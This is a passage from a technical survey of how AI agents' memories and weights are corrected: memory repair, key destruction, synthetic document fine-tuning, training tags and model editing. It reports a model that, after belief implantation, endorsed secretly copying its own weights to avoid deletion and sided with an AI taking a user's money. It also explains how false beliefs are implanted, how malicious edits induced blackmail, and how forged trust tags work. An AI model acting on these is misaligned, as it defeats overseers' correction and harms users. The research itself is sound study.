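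Retrieval alone did not reduce accuracy. After the correction, the model DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 98.4% of questions correctly with either history that contained no new versions. With the six extra versions, its accuracy fell to 64–68%, depending on the memory system, and it gave the outdated answer in about a fifth of cases.

The researchers measured how much of the search results the old claim occupied with a score they call echo density:

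$$D = \frac{\sum_i u_i\, a_i}{\sum_i u_i} \quad \text{with } u_i = \frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

If the record at rank $i$ descends from the old claim, $a_i$ is its similarity to that claim. Otherwise $a_i$ is 0. The weight $u_i$ is larger for records nearer the top. If a search returns five records, with the correction first and four near-copies of the old claim below it, the score is still about 0.66.

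In the experiment, the score was 0.93 before the correction and about 0.70 just after it. It then stayed between 0.65 and 0.69 through 30 more searches in which the agent saved nothing, so the old claim didn't fade just because the agent had stopped repeating it.

This is the circular support that Doyle's system excludes. Six notes recording that the agent chose A because B is unreliable all come from one verdict, though they look like six pieces of evidence. If the agent has written such a note after every order, it will have to weigh one new record about the warehouse against all of them.

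Li and colleagues tested a remedy that groups records by origin. Each group can supply only one record to the context, and a verified correction excludes the group it replaces, though the old records stay in the store. A final step checks the answer against the verified evidence. Across the histories with repeated retrieval, both with and without saving, average accuracy rose from 82.5% to 92.0% for DeepSeek and from 78.2% to 91.6% for Kimi K2.6. Part of the gain comes from the final step, which can copy a short answer directly from the correction.

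The remedy depends on a reliable correction. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered DeepSeek's accuracy from 37.8% to 21.2%, because it removed the old information without a sound replacement. In the main comparison, the researchers also supplied accurate labels of each record's origin. They planted the outdated answers themselves, so the results don't show how often an agent would build up such echoes in ordinary use.

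### Withdrawing and rebuilding what depended on the record

Removing every derived record would solve the problem but would also discard much useful memory. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) instead withdraws the affected records first and then tries to rebuild them. For Supplier B, the software would withdraw the verdict and the rule as soon as the buyer corrected the May record. It would then write new versions from the remaining evidence, check them, and put back only those that pass. A rule that depends on a verdict would return only if the verdict had also passed.

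Rebuilding takes computing time, so the system chooses which records are worth the effort:

$$\max_x \sum_i (w_i - \lambda c_i)\, x_i \quad \text{with } x_i \le x_j \text{ whenever } i \text{ needs } j$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if the system rebuilds record $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, $w_i$ is the record's value, $c_i$ is the effort needed to rebuild it, and $\lambda$ sets how much effort matters. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, the verdict has a value of 1 and takes 3 units of effort, and the rule has a value of 4 and takes 1 unit. Rebuilding the verdict alone would lose 2, but rebuilding both gains 1, so the system rebuilds both. A standard algorithm finds the best choice exactly.

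The researchers compared MemoRepair with six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, on records from tool use and long tasks. After a deletion, correction or change to a tool, the six systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records available. MemoRepair left none, because it withdraws everything linked to the changed record and the tests gave it a complete set of links.

MemoRepair recovered 91% to 94% of what a system that tried every possible repair recovered, with 57% to 76% of the effort. But even trying every repair restored only a minority of the records. After deletions in the tool-use tests, MemoRepair restored 22.4% of the records it considered repairable, compared with 24.6% when it tried everything. In the long tasks, the figures were 5.1% and 5.5%. MemoRepair restored more after corrections, 45.1% in the tool-use tests and 33.1% in the long tasks, because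 it could rebuild from the replacement. This gives the buyer another reason to correct the May record rather than delete it.

If the store lacks a link, the system will leave the affected record in use. Most of the stores described earlier don't keep parent records at all, so an operator who wanted this repair would have to start logging links before needing them.

Ameur and colleagues had more success at rebuilding, though with a simpler task. After they deleted 1% of the messages, the agent's question-answering score, which measures how many words its answers share with the correct ones, fell from 27.8 to 13.8. They then had the model summarise the affected sessions again from the remaining messages. Rebuilding 169 sessions took 19 minutes and brought the score back to 27.9. With records written from four messages at a time, the score started at 31.8 and fell only to 30.7 before any rebuilding.

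### Recomputing the session

For a session already under way, Yao and colleagues propose going back to the moment before the unwanted information arrived. Everything the agent computed up to that point is still valid, so the software keeps it. It then runs the later steps again without the information, which produces new summaries and plans. If the information arrived at step $\tau$ of a session with $T$ steps, the number of steps to run again is

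$$T - \tau + 1$$

If the agent read a verdict at step 15 of 20, the last six steps would have to run again. If it read the verdict at step 2, almost the whole session would have to run again.

The method matched, on every test, an agent that had never seen the information, including in the choice between providers. It recomputed 133 tokens on average, compared with 1,235 for restarting the whole session. The saving would be smaller for many systems, because ordinary software can already reuse the cache for the unchanged beginning of a text. A restart that did this recomputed 202 tokens.

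The remaining difference arises because the software can reload later steps that didn't depend on the unwanted information instead of generating them again. This works only if those steps have been identified. In the tests, half of the later steps were independent, and the researchers identified them for the software. If every later step depends on the information, the saving over the 202-token method disappears.

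Recomputing also can't undo what the agent has done outside the session. If it has already placed an order with Supplier A, a new run would only show that it might have chosen B. The method also assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same way. If the buyer wrote "Fine, go with A" because of the agent's warning about B, that message will still be in the new run.

Yao and colleagues tried a shortcut, removing only the cached numbers for the unwanted words. The information still came through in up to 93% of cases, because the model had already used those words when processing the text after them. The removal also made the agent's actions differ more from those of an agent that had never seen the information.

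### Destroying the keys

Both of these repairs trust the system to stop using the old material, even though copies may remain in files and backups. Ameur and colleagues use encryption to make the copies unreadable. They give each record a key, and compute the key of a derived record from the keys of its parents:

$$k_o = H\big(k_{p_1}, \dots, k_{p_m}, F(S, t_o)\big)$$

Here $k_{p_1}$ to $k_{p_m}$ are the parents' keys, and $H$ is a function that mixes them into a new key. An original record has no parents, so its key is just $F(S, t_o)$, a value computed from a secret $S$ and the record's identifier $t_o$. To forget a record, the system changes $S$ so that it can no longer produce the value for that identifier but still works for all others. Every copy of every derived record that needed the lost key then becomes unreadable, without the system having to find them.

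An attacker who held all the files and the current secret recovered 70 of the 71 planted secrets after ordinary deletion. When each record had its own independent key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model's summaries and facts stayed readable. With linked keys, the attacker recovered none. Deletion with linked keys took about 9 milliseconds in a store of a million records where each record had only original messages as parents.

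The protection depends on the cautious rule about parents, so it shares that rule's drawback. When the researchers added the protection to Mem0 and processed 60 messages, forgetting the messages with secrets left only 3 of 130 memories readable. This is because Mem0 shows the model the last ten messages whenever it writes something, which links almost everything together.

The method can't remove information that also appears in an independent message, or a copy that left the system before the request. It is also the wrong tool if the buyer might change their mind, because no one can recover a record whose key no longer exists. That permanence is the purpose when the record holds personal data. For a disputed verdict about a supplier, marking the derived records as out is safer, because Doyle's system can restore the verdict when its reasons return.

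Each derived record also has its own value in the formula, so the buyer could use linked keys more narrowly and forget only the verdict. That would make the verdict and the rule unreadable but leave both delivery records intact.

### Restoring an edited self-description

Some agents also read a description of their own character before each task, and memories written under one description can outlast it. In the experiment from *Layered Mutability* mentioned earlier, an edited self-description made an agent more decisive. The agent built up memories while the edit was in place, and then got its original description back. Its behaviour did not return to where it had started. The share of the change that remained was

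$$\frac{\text{restored} - \text{original}}{\text{edited} - \text{original}} = 0.68$$

For example, if the edit had raised a decisiveness score from 3 to 5, restoring the old description would have lowered it only to about 4.4. The paper attributes the remaining increase to memories written while the edited description was in place, which were still in the store.

The experiment used only one model family and five tasks, and another model judged how decisive the answers were. A small error in either difference can also change the ratio considerably. So 0.68 is weak evidence about the size of the effect in other agents, though the direction of the effect fits what Yao and colleagues found with the withdrawn preference.

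To undo an edit to an agent's self-description fully, an operator would also have to deal with the memories written while the edited version was in use. A log of each memory's parent records might not help, because a self-description is often part of the agent's instructions and not a record in the store. If everything in the context counted as a parent, the description would be included, but then every memory written while it was in use would count as depending on it. Tagging each memory with the version of the description in use at the time would at least let the operator find those memories and decide which to rebuild.

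## How does training on tagged records differ from storing them?

When an agent uses a stored record, the record's tag is still there. Training on a tagged document is different because the tag can affect only how the weights change, and the model no longer has the document or its tag when it answers a question. Suppose the manufacturer fine-tuned its purchasing agent on old supplier files, including the verdict "Supplier B is unreliable" with the tag "superseded". The agent might learn the verdict without learning that it no longer applies.

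The clearest evidence on this comes from synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), because researchers choose both the claim and the labels on the documents.

### From a claim to 40,000 documents

SDF implanted false facts more deeply than the other methods Slocum and colleagues compared. It starts with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. For the claim that traders unconsciously favour Fibonacci price levels, the description includes an invented researcher who discovered the effect in 2018, a study of 14 million trades, brain scans that explain the mechanism, and a hedge fund that profits from the effect. The description also covers what else would follow from the claim. For example, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, a reader would want to know whether a year was still the same length.

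Next, a language model lists types of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers. It generates ideas for specific documents of each type, then writes and revises each one. The documents average about 500 tokens, and generating 40,000 of them cost about $80 with the small commercial model that the researchers mostly used.

The researchers then put the same short marker, "DOCTAG", at the start of every document and add 40,000 ordinary web pages. They fine-tune the model to predict the text piece by piece, masking the marker as Sutradhar and Roger masked the system prompt.

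The variety of the documents matters a great deal. When the researchers trained the model on paraphrases of the description instead, it did about as well on direct questions but much worse at applying the claim to related subjects. The model usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and implausible claims needed more. A single verdict in the manufacturer's files would therefore probably have far less effect than the claims in these experiments, unless many emails and reports repeated it.

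Documents worked best when they agreed with the description and stated the claim clearly. Looking realistic helped much less. The apparent source made almost no difference. When the researchers replaced the invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removed them all, the model believed the claims about as strongly. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic. Code can use a source tag in a memory store to keep a record away from the model, whereas the source in these documents was only part of the text the model was trained to predict.

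### Why the marker and the web pages are needed

Without the marker and the web pages, the model brings up the implanted claim where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues implanted the false claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had won unanimous approval after strong trial results. When someone asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy, the model could mention Relyvrio.

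This happens because a model trained only on documents about Relyvrio can improve its predictions by predicting mentions of the drug everywhere. The web pages counteract this by adding many texts that never mention the drug. The model learns to associate the subject with the marker, so it learns what the documents contain but predicts mentions of the drug mainly after the marker, which ordinary users never type.

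The researchers tested the two parts separately and found that both contributed. Leaving out the web pages increased the unwanted mentions. Scoring the model on the marker, instead of masking it, weakened the implanted belief, especially on questions about its consequences. Even with the full procedure, the models mentioned the implanted subject somewhat more often than the original model.

The post *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* describes a version of SDF that drops the marker and the web pages to make the model more likely to use the implanted knowledge during tests.

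The marker has no meaning of its own, so as a tag on a stored record it would do nothing unless someone wrote a rule for it or explained it to the model. In training, it works because it appears before every document about the claim and never before the web pages.

### Documents labelled as false

A label with a clear meaning can have the opposite problem. Slocum and colleagues began every training document with a notice that the document was synthetic and meant to make a language model believe something false. A longer version also summarised the claims and identified the false parts. Another called the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan".

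When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the notice and identified the documents as false. But training on the same documents implanted the claims. The notices weakened egregiously false claims, such as inverse-cube gravity, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones.

Training a model on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about SDF before implanting a claim didn't weaken its belief in the claim either. The original Llama model rated most of the unlabelled documents as highly synthetic, yet still learned from them. A model's ability to judge a text when asked evidently doesn't control what it learns from that text.

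Instructing the model to pretend that false claims were true did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents, and began each with a system prompt that gave the false description, called it false, and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed the prompt after training, the model didn't believe the claims. The same instruction at the top of documents fully blocked belief in the egregious claims but only weakened belief in others.

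The researchers suggest that the model treats what it learns in such conversations as part of a role and doesn't change its ordinary beliefs. They didn't test this explanation directly. Alternatively, the model may have had less to learn because the prompt already contained the claims. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the longer notice also summarised the claims and didn't have this effect.

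The manufacturer therefore shouldn't rely on the word "superseded" to protect its agent during fine-tuning. Leaving the old verdict out of the training data would be safer, much as a filter keeps an untrustworthy record out of the context.

### Correcting the learning step

Sometimes a developer needs a model to know about a false claim without believing it. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) tries to achieve this by changing how the model learns from documents containing the claim. The work builds on a study by Mayne and colleagues, who call the failure of labels that mark claims as false "Negation Neglect". Penman reports that they found the same problem with behaviour, where a model trained on examples of misconduct labelled "forbidden" adopted the misconduct nearly as often as one trained on the same examples without the label.

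During fine-tuning, the software calculates a gradient, a set of numbers that indicates how to change each weight so that the model predicts the text better. Goggles is a set of small networks that add a correction $\hat{r}$ to the gradient $g$ before each change:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g + \hat{r}$$

The correction is meant to teach the model "this is a fictional story in which X happened" from a document that simply states X.

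To train the Goggles, Penman compares two copies of a model. The teacher has the document in its context, with an explanation that it is fictional. The student has learned the document through the Goggles and sees no explanation. Training adjusts the Goggles to reduce the difference between their answers:

$$L(\psi) = \sum_s \big[\mathrm{KL}_{\text{claim}}(\phi_s) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}_{\text{other}}(\phi_s)\big]$$

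Here $\psi$ is the weights of the Goggles, and $\phi_s$ is the student's weights after a short stretch of training $s$. KL measures how far the student's word probabilities are from the target. The first term covers questions about the claim, where the target is the teacher's answer. The second covers unrelated questions, where the student should still answer like the original model. Penman sets $\lambda$ to 1, so the two terms count equally.

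The Goggles stay fixed after training and can process new documents without labels or a teacher. Penman tested them on a claim that the singer Ed Sheeran won the Olympic 100 metres in 2024, a story about an invented dentist, 24 invented novelists, and 50 other invented subjects. The table shows the percentage of answers that treated the claims as false.

| Training method | Sheeran | Dentist | Novelists | Other subjects |
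|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents labelled as false | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, "fictional" | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| Goggles, "planted by Redwood Research" | 99 | 90 | 93 | 98 |

Scores on two general tests of knowledge and truthfulness stayed within the range of measurement error.

In the last row, the teacher gave a different explanation, attributing the documents to a safety test by Redwood Research. The student learned this source along with the claims. It named the source in 79% of the answers that rejected the dentist story and never mentioned it in answers to neutral questions. So the weights can retain provenance, at least in this form, but nobody could correct it by editing a field.

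The method has been shown to work only on Qwen3-8B, with training confined to a small set of added weights. Each new model or kind of label needs its own Goggles, which take roughly 190 hours of computing on a high-end processor. The figures for the novelists and other invented subjects depend on a fairly weak judge, the original Qwen3-8B. Penman also warns that the label may not take effect if fine-tuning changes the weights in smaller steps than those used to train the Goggles, though the Sheeran and dentist tests still worked with smaller steps over a longer run.

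A simpler alternative uses the teacher throughout fine-tuning. It did about as well on Sheeran (95%) and better on the dentist (100%), but it needs new questions and teacher answers for every subject. Penman tested neither method on information that had once been true. "Superseded" might be harder to teach than "fictional", because the model would have to learn that a verdict was reasonable in May but no longer applies.

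### Tags that a model learns to trust

Training tags can also work without special machinery if the training data makes them useful to the model. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024) showed this using random six-letter strings as tags.

The training texts used meaningless aliases for famous people. Some texts defined an alias after a tag, for example by stating that "xyz" stands for Cleopatra. Others asked questions about xyz, such as what xyz did, and gave the answer. Definitions after one tag always matched these answers, while definitions after a second tag never did. For example, a definition with the second tag might link an alias to Socrates when the answers described someone else.

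In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions, each with one of the two tags, but no questions, so nothing in this stage showed which definitions were useful. The model still answered later questions better when the new definition had the reliable tag. It had learned to take in more from some texts than from others, which the researchers call implicit meta-learning. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it was larger in larger models.

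The researchers also varied how often the tags were right. When they were right 95% of the time, the tag outweighed the evidence, and the model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag. A trust level in a memory store has the same weakness if code filters by source alone, but an operator can make an exception for a single record in the store.

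One possible mechanism involves the gradients. Learning a definition helps with a question about the same alias if both call for similar changes to the weights. The researchers measured this as an average similarity:

$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\cos\big(\nabla D_i,\ \nabla Q_{ij}\big)$$

Here $\nabla D_i$ is the gradient for definition $i$, and $\nabla Q_{ij}$ is the gradient for the $j$-th of its $k$ questions. The cosine is 1 if the gradients point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. After the first stage, the similarity was higher for new definitions with the reliable tag, so learning them would also improve the answers to their questions. The researchers think this is part of the explanation but don't know what causes the similarity.

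They also trained linear probes on the model's activations to find out which tag had accompanied an alias. With the usual word order, the probes failed. The model probably doesn't look up the tag when it answers. The tag seems to have done its work during training and then left no trace that this method could find. (With the alias placed before the tag, the probes succeeded.)

The models learned to use random tags, whereas those of Slocum and colleagues ignored plain English warnings. This is probably because the tags mattered in training, where using definitions with the reliable tag improved the model's answers and using the others made them worse. Nothing in SDF rewards the model for heeding a warning, since it has to predict the false text either way.

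*Alignment pretraining could backfire* uses the work on implicit meta-learning to argue that models may learn to recognise synthetic documents as fabricated and give them less weight, which could make synthetic document finetuning (SDF) less effective in future. So far, the models in Slocum and colleagues' tests have recognised the documents as fabricated but still learned from them. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also used only artificial data, and they have not explained why a tag the model had never seen worked better than the reliable tag when they asked for the name behind an alias.

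### Source addresses in pretraining

Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, offers more opportunity to teach it what tags mean. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested a method called MeCo, which puts the source's web address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. MeCo masks the tag, as in SDF, and leaves the addresses out for the last 10% of training so that the model also works without them.

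A model with 1.6 billion weights reached the same average score on ten tests as one trained the ordinary way on 50% more text. The researchers had the resources for only one run of each experiment, but they found gains with several model sizes and collections of text.

Starting a prompt with a web address also steered the model. On a test of common sense, it answered 60.9% of questions correctly when the prompt began with factmonster.com, a trivia site, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. Starting with Wikipedia's address made toxic output much less likely. Invented addresses also worked if they suggested the right kind of site.

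MeCo also worked when the researchers replaced the addresses with meaningless codes, and they conclude that the tags mainly help by grouping documents from the same source. The model learns what text from each source is like, and an address in the prompt leads it to produce similar text. It can do this without having learned that Wikipedia is true and 4chan is false.

Models can come to depend on such tags. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained small models on artificial sentences built from known grammar rules. Only some models saw tags that identified the rules. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of a sentence, without tags, and checked whether it could finish the sentence grammatically.

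| Symbols given | Correct without tags in training (%) | Correct after training with full tags (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 83.4 | 74.0 |
| 25 | 81.6 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 83.4 | 82.4 |

With only five symbols, the tag-trained model couldn't identify which rules applied, probably because it had relied on the tags for that. Less detailed tags did less harm and gave a small advantage on longer beginnings. Real language is far more varied than these sentences, so the exact figures won't apply to it. But records in a memory store are often a single line, so if a developer trained a model to rely on source tags, it would be worth checking how the model handles short records without them.

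### A signal that text can't overwrite

An address at the start of a prompt has another weakness, because later text can override it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain this with a model that has learned from Wikipedia and Reddit. To predict the next token $w$, the model must in effect guess the source $s$ from the text so far, $c$:

$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_{s} P(s \mid c)\, P(w \mid c, s)$$

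The factor $P(s \mid c)$ is the model's estimate of $s$, and anyone who adds text can change it. A few sentences in the style of Reddit may be enough to make the model continue in that style. If the model receives $s$ separately, it doesn't have to infer $s$ from the text.

The researchers built a model called Mancelle-3B around this idea. It has a second input for a list of features that the coming text should have or avoid. The part of the model that generates text can read this input, but the text cannot change it. During pretraining, software labelled each stretch of text with features from a vocabulary of 844. The researchers also spliced documents together, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the features more useful.

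The researchers then set the model to express certain concepts and searched for additions to the user's request that would suppress them. In one such test, Mancelle-3B kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept, while Qwen2.5-3B, steered by an ordinary instruction in its prompt, kept 26%. Pythia-2.8B, an older model that the researchers trained to follow steering instructions in its prompt, is a fairer comparison, and it kept 85%. When the attacker could optimise the numbers that represent the added words, Mancelle-3B kept 81%, compared with 33% to 42% for two versions of Pythia.

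The text still has some indirect influence, because Mancelle-3B predicts features for its next stretch of text from what it has already written, and the operator's setting is blended with that prediction. An attacker who could write directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the operator's control. Mancelle-3B also answered only 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, while Qwen2.5-3B, which had far more training, answered 57%.

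Any tag printed in the context can be forged, because a malicious record can include the words "trust level: high" and the model reads them through the same input as the real tag. The design from Castillo and colleagues could help by carrying trust levels through a separate input, where no record could forge them. But they tested only which concepts a reply expressed, and an operator can't add such an input to an existing model by editing its memory store.

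### What else training changes

Unlike a stored record, a belief implanted by SDF can affect the model even when nothing related to it comes up. Slocum and colleagues ran a small model on ordinary web text unrelated to the claim, and compared its activations before and after a version of SDF that used neither the marker nor web pages. The differences still strongly reflected the implanted subject. When the researchers amplified these differences, the model produced text like its training documents.

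SDF can also make a model worse at telling real content from invented content. The trained models rated synthetic documents about their own implanted claims as more realistic than the original model did. For some plausible claims, they rated these documents as more realistic than ordinary web pages. This fits Sutradhar and Roger's finding that SDF models were more likely to accept invented things as real.

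Training can change a model's attitudes as well as its factual knowledge. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training a model on liberal or conservative conversations changed its political views. The change was smaller on questions less related to the training material, but the training still affected the model's behaviour on a test of gender bias.

Such effects can be uneven after SDF. In a small informal experiment, a researcher trained Qwen3-32B on 6,903 documents about an invented report from 2027, which concluded that certain advanced AI systems are moral persons. The researcher then asked 50 questions about an AI system that had taken money from its user because it felt exploited. The original model almost never sided with the AI system, while the trained model did so in 38% of answers. Describing the report in the original model's prompt had a larger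 effect than the training.

In longer interviews about AI welfare, the trained model applied the finding to itself, although the report didn't cover that model. In one interview it endorsed secretly copying its own weights to avoid deletion. But in five workplace scenarios involving conflicts between people and AI systems, it behaved much like the original model. The researcher suspects that it needed a cue, such as the year 2027, to apply the belief. The experiment can't show how common either result would be, because each scenario was run only about five times and the training data included no ordinary web pages.

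Like a stored record, a belief trained into the weights can go unused when it is relevant. An agent trained to regard Supplier B as reliable might praise B when asked about suppliers but still pass it over in a routine order that looks nothing like the training documents. It might also become less cautious about suppliers that the documents never mentioned. With a stored record, the operator can at least check whether the software retrieved it for a given order.

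## How does editing a model's weights differ from editing its records?

Model editing is meant to let someone change one fact in the weights and leave the rest alone, which is the main convenience of a memory store. Software can find and replace a record by its identifier. Facts in the weights have no identifiers, so the best-known editing methods treat part of the model as a lookup table.

### One fact, one change to a matrix

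*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which edits a feed-forward layer. The layer's last step multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix. ROME treats the input list as a key and the output list as a value. When a model reads "The capital of France is", the key represents France, and the value helps make "Paris" the likely next word.

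Suppose a researcher wants the model to answer "Marseille". ROME picks a layer near the middle of the model, where experiments suggest that the model recalls facts. It runs the sentence through the model and reads off the key at the last token of the subject, "France". Next, it searches for a new value, adjusting the numbers until inserting them as the layer's output makes the model answer "Marseille". It then changes the matrix so that the old key produces the new value:

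$$\hat{W} = W_0 + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = (v_e - W_0 k_e)\,\frac{k_e^\top C_0^{-1}}{k_e^\top C_0^{-1} k_e}$$

Here $W_0$ is the original matrix, $\hat{W}$ the edited one, and $\Delta$ the change. The key is $k_e$, written as a row in $k_e^\top$, and the new value is $v_e$. The layer's old value is $W_0 k_e$, so the bracket is the difference between the new value and the old one. $C_0$ describes which patterns are common in the keys of ordinary text, and its inverse $C_0^{-1}$ reduces the change's effect on them. The denominator is a single number that sets the size of the change. The change is "rank-one" because it is one column multiplied by one row.

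Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_e$ gives exactly $v_e$. For any other key $k$, the formula gives

$$\hat{W}k = W_0 k + s\,(v_e - W_0 k_e), \qquad s = \frac{k_e^\top C_0^{-1} k}{k_e^\top C_0^{-1} k_e}$$

The number $s$ measures how closely $k$ resembles the edited key. If $s$ is 0.3, the value for $k$ shifts by 30% of the change intended for the edited key. Suppose the manufacturer had fine-tuned its model on years of complaints about Supplier B and then used ROME to replace "unreliable" with "reliable". Other suppliers probably have similar keys, so the edit would partly affect them too.

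Meng and colleagues designed ROME to study how models store facts, not for large-scale use. It edits one fact at a time, in one direction. Changing what the model says after "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" doesn't change what it says after "The Space Needle is", so altering both takes two edits. Similarly, an edit to "Supplier B is" might not affect the answer to "Which suppliers are unreliable?"

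### Many edits in the same weights

MEMIT, which the ROME team introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), spreads changes over several layers and can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. It is also less strict about each one. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the edited key to produce the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT keeps the total error small:

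$$\min_{\hat{W}}\ \lambda\,\lVert \hat{W}K_0 - W_0K_0 \rVert^2 + \lVert \hat{W}K_E - V_E \rVert^2$$

$K_0$ holds keys whose values should stay the same, while $K_E$ and $V_E$ hold the keys and new values of all the edits. The first term penalises damage to preserved facts, and the second penalises edits that miss their target. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. With this form, a single calculation can handle a whole batch of edits.

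MEMIT can still sacrifice some preserved facts to make its edits fit. AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, confines the change to directions that the preserved keys don't use. It multiplies the change by a matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$, and therefore

$$(W_0 + \Delta P)K_0 = W_0K_0$$

The preserved keys in $K_0$ produce the same values as before. But these keys come only from a sample of text, so a fact outside the sample can still shift.

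Repeated edits have been a persistent weakness of model editing. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) used two editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, to change one fact after another in GPT-J. Both methods increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts and lost earlier edits, though ROME lost almost three times as many edits as MEMIT.

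Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, ran a newer comparison on Llama 3 8B using a set of factual questions. Their method, MEMOIR, is unrelated to the 2026 memory system of the same name. The table shows the average of three scores between 0 and 1: reliability on the edited questions, generalisation to reworded versions of them, and locality, which measures whether answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

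| Method | 1 edit | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.09 | Not reported |
| ROME | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Not reported |
| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| GRACE | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| MEMOIR (2025) | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

After 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit still answered 84% of the edited questions correctly, but its locality, which measures how well unrelated answers are preserved, had fallen to 0.56. The developers of the winning method ran this test and applied the edits one at a time, which puts MEMIT at a disadvantage because it can process them in batches.

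A memory store doesn't degrade in this way. Adding a thousandth record doesn't change the text of the first, although the search may find the first one less often.

### Editing a personality

An attitude is harder to write as a key and a value than a fact such as a country's capital. *Personality Editing for Language Models through Adjusting Self-Referential Queries* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does so by treating the model's statements about itself as facts. Its method, PALETTE, uses questions based on the Myers-Briggs personality test, which sorts people by four pairs of traits, such as thinking and feeling. One question is whether emotional appeals or factual arguments usually persuade the model more. If the model would continue "I usually feel more persuaded by" with "emotionally", PALETTE uses a version of ROME to make the next word "factual". The subject of the edit is "I", and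 PALETTE makes 12 such edits for each trait.

The researchers then had the edited models reply to people describing their day or their troubles, and used GPT-4o to estimate how often the replies expressed the intended trait. The table shows these percentages for two of the eight traits. Fine-tuning used roughly 10,000 to 23,000 examples per trait.

| Method | Thinking, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Extraversion, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Thinking, Mistral 7B | Extraversion, Mistral 7B |
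|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.5 | 41.0 | 38.1 | 47.6 |
| Prompt | 30.5 | 71.6 | 58.5 | 69.9 |
| Fine-tuning | 61.0 | 70.6 | 43.9 | 60.4 |
| PALETTE | 62.0 | 52.4 | 44.4 | 48.5 |
| PALETTE and prompt | 66.5 | 72.8 | 59.1 | 71.1 |

On the small Qwen model, PALETTE did better than a prompt on five of the eight traits, and it raised the thinking rate, which the prompt had lowered. On Mistral, the prompt did better than PALETTE on all eight. Combining PALETTE with the prompt gave the highest rate for every trait on both models. A stored self-description reaches the model as text, as a prompt does, so for a model like Mistral it might change the tone of replies more than 12 weight edits would.

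More edits didn't always help. On Qwen, the thinking rate rose from 51.5% with 4 edits to 62.0% with 12, then fell to 60.1% with 16. Extraversion fell from 52.4% with 12 edits to 47.5% with 16.

Hwang and colleagues also report that PALETTE makes a personality more stable when a prompt asks for the opposite trait. They measure this as

$$R = \frac{1}{|p - 0.5|}$$

where $p$ is how often the model expresses the trait that the opposing prompt requests. The formula gives the best score to a model that expresses that trait exactly half the time. A model that resisted firmly and expressed it in only 20% of its replies would score 3.3, while one that gave in 60% of the time would score 10. The measure therefore rewards neutrality more than a stable personality.

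Most edits had little effect on the quality of replies. The exception was "perceiving", a preference for spontaneity, which lowered the naturalness of Qwen's replies from 4.08 to 3.64 out of 5. The paper reports a similar decline for Mistral, but the scores it prints for Mistral are identical to Qwen's, so they don't independently confirm the result.

PALETTE changes the general style of a model's responses, and the experiments didn't test the model's choices. An edit towards "thinking" might make the purchasing agent sound more analytical about every supplier without changing which one gets the order.

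### Editing ethical behaviour

Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, come closer to editing a model's choices. They ask a model how it would behave in a situation, then edit the model to change its answer. In one illustration, the model plays a security guard who sees someone shoplifting. Before the edit, it detains the shoplifter and calls the authorities. After a malicious edit, it blackmails the shoplifter.

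Their test set, BehaviorBench, has 1,001 moral scenarios from ten collections. Some edits change how the model behaves in a situation, as in the shoplifting case, and others change its moral judgement of an action described in the scenario. The researchers compared ROME with FT-M, which fine-tunes selected layers, and with in-context editing, which puts the desired behaviour into the prompt without changing the weights. They tested 9 models with public weights and 20 proprietary ones.

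ROME and FT-M succeeded more consistently than in-context editing, for both harmful and helpful edits. The paper shows success rates as bar charts without printed values, so exact comparisons are difficult. On proprietary models, whose weights outsiders can't change, only in-context editing was possible. It worked much better for helpful edits than for harmful ones, because these models often refused instructions to behave badly. Claude 3.7, o1 and o3 resisted harmful edits better than the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o.

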